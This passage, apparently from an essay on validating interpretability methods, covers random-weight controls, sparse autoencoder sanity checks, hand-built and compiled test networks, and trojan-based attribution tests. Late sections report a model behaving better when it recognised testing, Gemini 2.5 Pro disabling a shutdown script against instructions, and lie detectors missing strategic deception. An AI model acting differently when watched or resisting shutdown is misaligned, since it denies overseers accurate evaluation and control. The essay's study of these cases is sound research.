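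The test also can't show whether a method detects mechanisms, because randomising the weights changes both the function that the network computes and the way it computes it. The input gradient passes because it depends on the function, yet it is identical for networks A and B, which find the larger of two numbers in different ways. Passing the test is therefore no evidence for claim 3 or 4, though failing it may mean that a method ignores the network altogether.

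### Features found in random transformers

Methods that read a network's internals need the same control. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, applied it to sparse autoencoders. Researchers often judge an autoencoder's features by how well a language model can describe them:

1. Show the language model texts that activate a feature, and ask it to describe what the feature responds to.
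2. Mark some words in other texts. In some texts these are words that activate the feature, and in others they are not.
3. Give the language model its own description, and ask which texts have the correct words marked.
4. Score how well it separates the two kinds of text. Guessing gives 0.5.

Heap and colleagues did this with Pythia language models of 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, using 100 features from each autoencoder. They compared the trained models with versions that had random weights. For the largest model, the scores overlapped. They also ran a control in which each occurrence of a word was given fresh random numbers as input. It scored close to chance, so the measure can detect a complete lack of structure. But the random versions of the smallest model scored lower than the trained one, and an earlier study of one-layer transformers also found a clear difference.

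The descriptions of the random models' features may have been correct. A random transformer still gives the same word similar activations each time, so an autoencoder can find a feature that responds to that word, and "responds to the word *river*" correctly describes such a feature. But the high score isn't evidence that the model had learned anything.

A simple additional measure did distinguish the trained models from the random ones. Heap and colleagues calculated the entropy of each feature's activity over different words, which is 0 bits for a feature that responds to only one word and 3 bits for one that responds equally to eight. Entropy rose in the later layers of the trained models, as one would expect if the features there were more abstract, while features in the random models did not become more complex with depth. Heap and colleagues claim only that the usual average scores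 can't establish that autoencoders have found what trained models have learned, not that autoencoders miss it.

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) kept the trained model but fixed part of the autoencoder at random values, either the directions of its features or the pattern of their activity. These partly random autoencoders scored 0.87 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for fully trained ones. They scored 0.69 against 0.72 on detecting properties of the input, and 0.73 against 0.72 on editing the model's behaviour.

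The last pair of numbers matters most for claim 3. If editing a feature changes the output as expected, that shows the edit works. But if a partly random autoencoder allows equally good edits, successful edits aren't evidence that an autoencoder's features are units the model itself uses.

### The dead salmon and what to compare a finding with

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found places in the salmon whose activity seemed to predict the emotions in the photographs. The analysis made many comparisons without correcting for their number, so some came out positive by chance.

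*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that interpretability has the same problem in a more stubborn form, since correcting for multiple comparisons doesn't always remove it. The paper proposes treating every explanation as a statistical estimate and testing it against explicit alternatives, starting with a network that computes at random. The experimenter runs the whole method on B randomised copies of the network and calculates

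p = (1 + number of copies that score at least as well) / (B + 1)

ICE uses the same formula with random words in place of random networks. The lowest possible p-value with 20 copies is 1/21, or about 0.048, so 20 copies are enough for a test at the usual 5% level.

The paper applies this to three probes, with 100 randomised copies in each case.

| What the probe predicts | Model | Compared with a simple baseline | Compared with randomised copies |
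|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of film reviews | BERT | Every layer does better | No layer is distinguishable |
| Parts of speech | BERT | Every layer does better | Only the middle layers do better |
| Location of named places | Pythia 160M | Far better | The final layers do better |

For the places, the researchers kept the trained word embeddings, the vectors a model looks up for each word before processing it, and randomised the rest of the model. The embeddings alone accounted for about 45% of the variation in latitude and longitude, and still accounted for about 38% after passing through the random layers. A researcher who compared the last layer only with guessing would have credited the whole model with geographic information that was mostly already in the embeddings. The trained layers did add some information, and comparing them with the random layers shows roughly how much.

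The choice of random control determines what the experiment tests. Randomising all the weights tests whether training mattered at all. Keeping the trained embeddings and randomising the rest tests whether the later layers contributed, and using a half-trained copy tests whether a finding depends on the later part of training.

The same idea could improve removal benchmarks. An experimenter could make attribution maps from 100 randomised copies of a classifier, then score them and the map under test on the trained classifier, since raw scores aren't comparable across networks. The randomised copies' maps would often be harder to beat than a random order, because they can still follow the outline of an object. Similarly, Jain and colleagues scored maps from other trained networks on ResNet-50 and found that they did about as well as ResNet-50's own maps.

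Beating random networks is still a weak test, as *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* acknowledges. A false account of a trained network can easily beat the results from 100 networks that have learned nothing. The paper also asks researchers to name the rival explanations that their evidence rules out, and to report all the remaining explanations if there are several. It exempts exploratory work, which aims to generate hypotheses rather than test them.

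### Why planting a feature in the data is not enough

A more demanding check is to run a method on a network whose workings are already known. Many researchers have tried to create such networks by controlling the training data. They make a dataset in which, for example, only the shapes in an image determine the label, train a network on it to near-perfect accuracy, and penalize an attribution method if it highlights anything other than the shapes.

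Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *AttributionLab*, point out that a network can get every answer right without using the features its designers intended. A network that tells squares from circles might use only the corners. In one of their experiments, the designers intended the network to use objects at both the centre and the edge of an image. The trained network reached 100% accuracy on the training data but used only the objects at the edge. Scoring attribution maps against both sets of objects would have penalised a correct map for leaving out the centre. The artificial data that Hooker and colleagues used to introduce ROAR have the opposite problem, since a model can depend on features that the designers labelled uninformative.

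Zhang and colleagues avoid this by setting the network's weights by hand. Their main network receives an image with patches of several colours and reports which colour covers the most pixels. To do this it has to recognise exact colour values, which it builds up from ReLU units. For whole numbers x and i, the expression

ReLU(ReLU(x − i) − ReLU(x − i − 1))

is 1 if x is greater than i, and 0 otherwise. Subtracting the version for "greater than 5" from the version for "greater than 4" gives a unit that is active only when x is exactly 5. Three such units, for the red, green and blue values, feed another unit that is active only if all three match. The rest of the network adds up the matching pixels for each colour.

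The resulting network has 17 layers and about 675,000 weights. Its designers know which pixels count for or against each answer, and that each pixel of a given colour counts equally. They compared attribution maps with these known contributions using the F1 score, which is high only if a map highlights most of the relevant pixels and little else. They set the pass mark at 0.5.

| Method | Result |
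|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients and occlusion | Pass if the baseline is the image's true background colour, fail if it is black |
| LIME | Passes or fails depending on how the experimenter divides the image into regions |
| DeepSHAP, a fast approximation of SHAP | Finds the relevant pixels but often gets the sign wrong |
| Grad-CAM | Passes for pixels that count in favour of the answer, which are all it is designed to show |

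The true background was a very dark grey (red, green and blue values of 20 out of 255), so a difference that most people would barely notice decided whether Integrated Gradients passed. Nobody knows the true background for a photograph.

### Testing the removal benchmarks themselves

Because Zhang and colleagues knew the correct attributions, they could also check whether removal benchmarks rank attribution methods correctly. They built one version of the network that ignores colours it wasn't designed for, and another that reacts to them arbitrarily, to imitate a trained network that receives unfamiliar inputs. The table gives the rank correlation between each benchmark's ranking of the methods and their ranking by F1 score. Sensitivity-N removes random sets of pixels and checks whether the drop in output correlates with the pixels' total attribution.

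| Benchmark | Ignores unfamiliar colours | Reacts to unfamiliar colours |
|---|---|---|
| Insertion | 0.42 | 0.02 |
| Deletion | 0.61 | 0.47 |
| Sensitivity-N | 0.81 | 0.65 |

This is some of the most direct evidence that distribution shift distorts the scores. The two versions of the network use the same pixels on ordinary images, yet the insertion ranking went from moderately informative to useless, while the deletion ranking degraded less.

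The correlations in the first column aren't perfect either, although unfamiliar colours had no effect there. Part of the disagreement probably arises because the F1 score depends on the sizes of the attributions, while insertion and deletion use only their order. A method that ranks the pixels well but spreads small attributions over the background could do well on deletion and badly on F1.

The results apply to claims 1 and 2, since the correct answer is a map of the input. A method that passes may still fail on other networks, as with DiFull, the test Rao and colleagues built from disconnected photographs. The experiments cover only networks for images and simple numerical inputs. Zhang and colleagues also acknowledge that their hand-built network doesn't fully resemble a trained one.

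### Transformers with a known algorithm

To check methods that make mechanistic claims, researchers need networks whose algorithm they know. In 2023, Lindner and colleagues at Google DeepMind introduced Tracr, which produces such networks by compiling a short program into the weights of a transformer. The programmer writes in RASP, a small language whose operations correspond to what attention heads and other layers can do. The compiler gives each variable its own place in the activations.

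An experimenter can run a circuit-finding method on a network compiled from a program and compare the result with the program line by line. Miller and colleagues found with their compiled transformer that the correct circuit can still depend on the kind of ablation.

Unlike trained weights, compiled weights are mostly zeros. Compiled networks also store each variable separately, whereas trained networks seem to store many features in overlapping sets of neurons. A method could do well on a compiled network because nothing overlaps, or do badly for reasons that never arise in practice. A sparse autoencoder, for example, is designed to separate overlapping features, which compiled networks don't have.

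Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues tried to close this gap in 2024 with InterpBench, a set of transformers that acquire a chosen algorithm through training. The training has three goals:

- The network should give the right answers.
- When the experimenter swaps in an activation from another input, the output should change as the algorithm predicts.
- Swapping activations outside the intended circuit should leave the output unchanged.

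They found that networks trained this way kept the intended circuit and had more realistic weights than Tracr's. They also trained a network to choose names using a circuit like the one Wang and colleagues described in GPT-2.

The added realism makes the correct answer slightly less certain. A compiled network follows its program by construction, but the evidence that an InterpBench network follows the intended algorithm comes from interchange interventions. These show that the variables are where they should be, but not how the network computes each one from the previous ones. The third goal also discourages backup parts outside the circuit, which ordinary training allows. Such parts can greatly complicate an ablation, as GPT-2's backup name movers do.

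Failure on these networks is therefore more informative than success. If a method can't recover a five-line program from a clean network, that failure needs a good explanation before anyone relies on the method for a language model. Success shows that a method can work when there is one algorithm, little redundancy and no overlap, but we don't know how often all three conditions hold in ordinarily trained networks.

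### Predicting the effect of a planted fault

An explanation of an ordinary network can still gain support by correctly predicting results that played no part in building the explanation, but such predictions can fail. Google DeepMind's interpretability team expected a classifier built on a few sparse autoencoder features to handle unfamiliar inputs better than an ordinary probe, because its features were easier to interpret. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, the team's 2025 account of why it changed direction, reports that this turned out to be mostly false.

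In 2023, Casper and colleagues ran a similar test of attribution maps using trojans, which are faults deliberately trained into a network. A network with a trojan behaves normally until a particular pattern, called the trigger, appears in the image, and then gives an answer that the attacker chose. The experimenter can confirm that the trigger affects the answer by adding it and watching the answer change, whereas planting a feature does not usually guarantee that the feature affects the answer.

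They tested 16 attribution methods from Captum, a widely used software library. For each image, they measured the average absolute difference between the attribution map and a mask that was 1 on the trigger and 0 elsewhere. They did the same for an edge detector and a blank map of zeros. Most methods beat the edge detector most of the time, but 15 of the 16 almost always did worse than the blank map. The exception was occlusion, which is well suited to the task because covering the trigger switches the fault off.

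A map can make the trigger obvious to anyone looking at it and still score worse than the blank map. Suppose the trigger covers 100 pixels out of 10,000. The blank map is wrong by 1 on those 100 pixels, so its average error is 0.01. A map that gives every trigger pixel a 1 and every other pixel 0.05 has an average error of about 0.05, five times as high. But a map that marked only a single trigger pixel would beat the blank one, so the standard isn't high. The result is good evidence that most of these maps are cluttered, and weaker evidence that they would mislead a person searching for a trojan.

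Casper's more general objection is that an attribution map shows which parts of one input mattered, so it reveals little about inputs very different from those already examined. Someone with a set of test images could learn much the same by looking at which images the network gets wrong, and Casper knew of no study that had compared the two approaches. The limitation is serious for trojans, because a trigger that is in none of the available images can't appear on any map.

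The word-swapping experiments by Mudrakarta and colleagues are a partial answer, since they used attributions to build new questions that the network got wrong. Casper mentions another case, in which attributions helped people fool a language classifier by altering texts. This took a lot of human effort, and the altered texts stayed close to the originals. Both cases suggest that attributions can guide a search near familiar inputs, but neither shows that they help with less familiar ones.

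### Judging explanations by what they are useful for

Google DeepMind's team draws a broader lesson from its failed prediction. *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) describes how the team gave up on fully reverse-engineering networks and began to judge its work by concrete tasks. The team had spent much of 2024 improving sparse autoencoders, and measured progress by how accurately the autoencoders reproduced a model's activations with few active features. In hindsight, it was unclear what a somewhat lower error meant. The team says it learned far more from tasks with a definite outcome.

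Its main example comes from Anthropic's tests before the release of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The rate of misaligned behaviour had dropped to 0%, but the model had become much better at recognising when it was being tested. Researchers found a direction in its activations associated with this awareness, and when they subtracted it, the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to roughly 8%. Sparse autoencoders did no better than this simpler technique.

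This was clearly useful, because the original tests had given false reassurance, but it is more limited as evidence about mechanism. It supports a version of claim 3, that this direction affects how the model behaves in tests. It doesn't show how the model detects that it is being tested, and the subtraction might also have disturbed something else that restrains the behaviour. Subtracting random directions of the same size would help to distinguish the direction's own effect from that kind of disturbance. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* similarly warns that a practical benchmark without a random control can produce false discoveries.

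Some tasks need no internal evidence. The DeepMind team investigated why Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that was about to shut it down, even when instructed to allow the shutdown. They read the model's written reasoning and suspected that it was confused about whether to finish its maths problems first. When they changed the prompt to make clear that the shutdown took priority, the model always complied. The team had confirmed a new prediction from their explanation without looking inside the model. The prediction was about behaviour, so it supports claim 2.

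A task that scores only the outcome therefore has the same limit as a removal benchmark, because any method that produces the right outcome gets full marks. The team recognises that a lie detector could similarly do perfectly on a benchmark by catching only explicit admissions, such as a model writing that it should lie, and still miss a model that deceives strategically. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, a forum post, goes further, arguing that the two aims can't coexist because researchers who have a score to improve will stop trying to understand the model.

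That seems too strong, since a task can be about understanding. The DeepMind team gives the example of an experiment in which some researchers trained a hidden goal into a model and others tried to discover it. They also suggest that researchers who propose an explanation should derive a prediction from it and test that prediction. A successful prediction is stronger evidence for the proposed mechanism if rival explanations predict something else.

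We could run such a test on networks A and B, for example. Both return the larger of two non-negative numbers, so we can't tell which one we have by predicting its outputs on ordinary inputs. But if we double the weight that connects the difference unit to the output, A computes ReLU(x₁) + 2 ReLU(x₂ − x₁), while B computes ReLU(x₂) + 2 ReLU(x₁ − x₂).

| Input | Before the edit, A or B | After the edit, A | After the edit, B |
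|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 1) | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| (1, 3) | 3 | 5 | 3 |
| (2, 2) | 2 | 2 | 2 |

A researcher who believes the network is A must predict 3 for the first input and 5 for the second, and one who believes it is B must predict the reverse. Testing the third input would not help decide between them. If the network returns 3 and then 5, that rules out B, but the result also fits an account that agrees with A about the difference unit's value and disagrees about how the network computes it.
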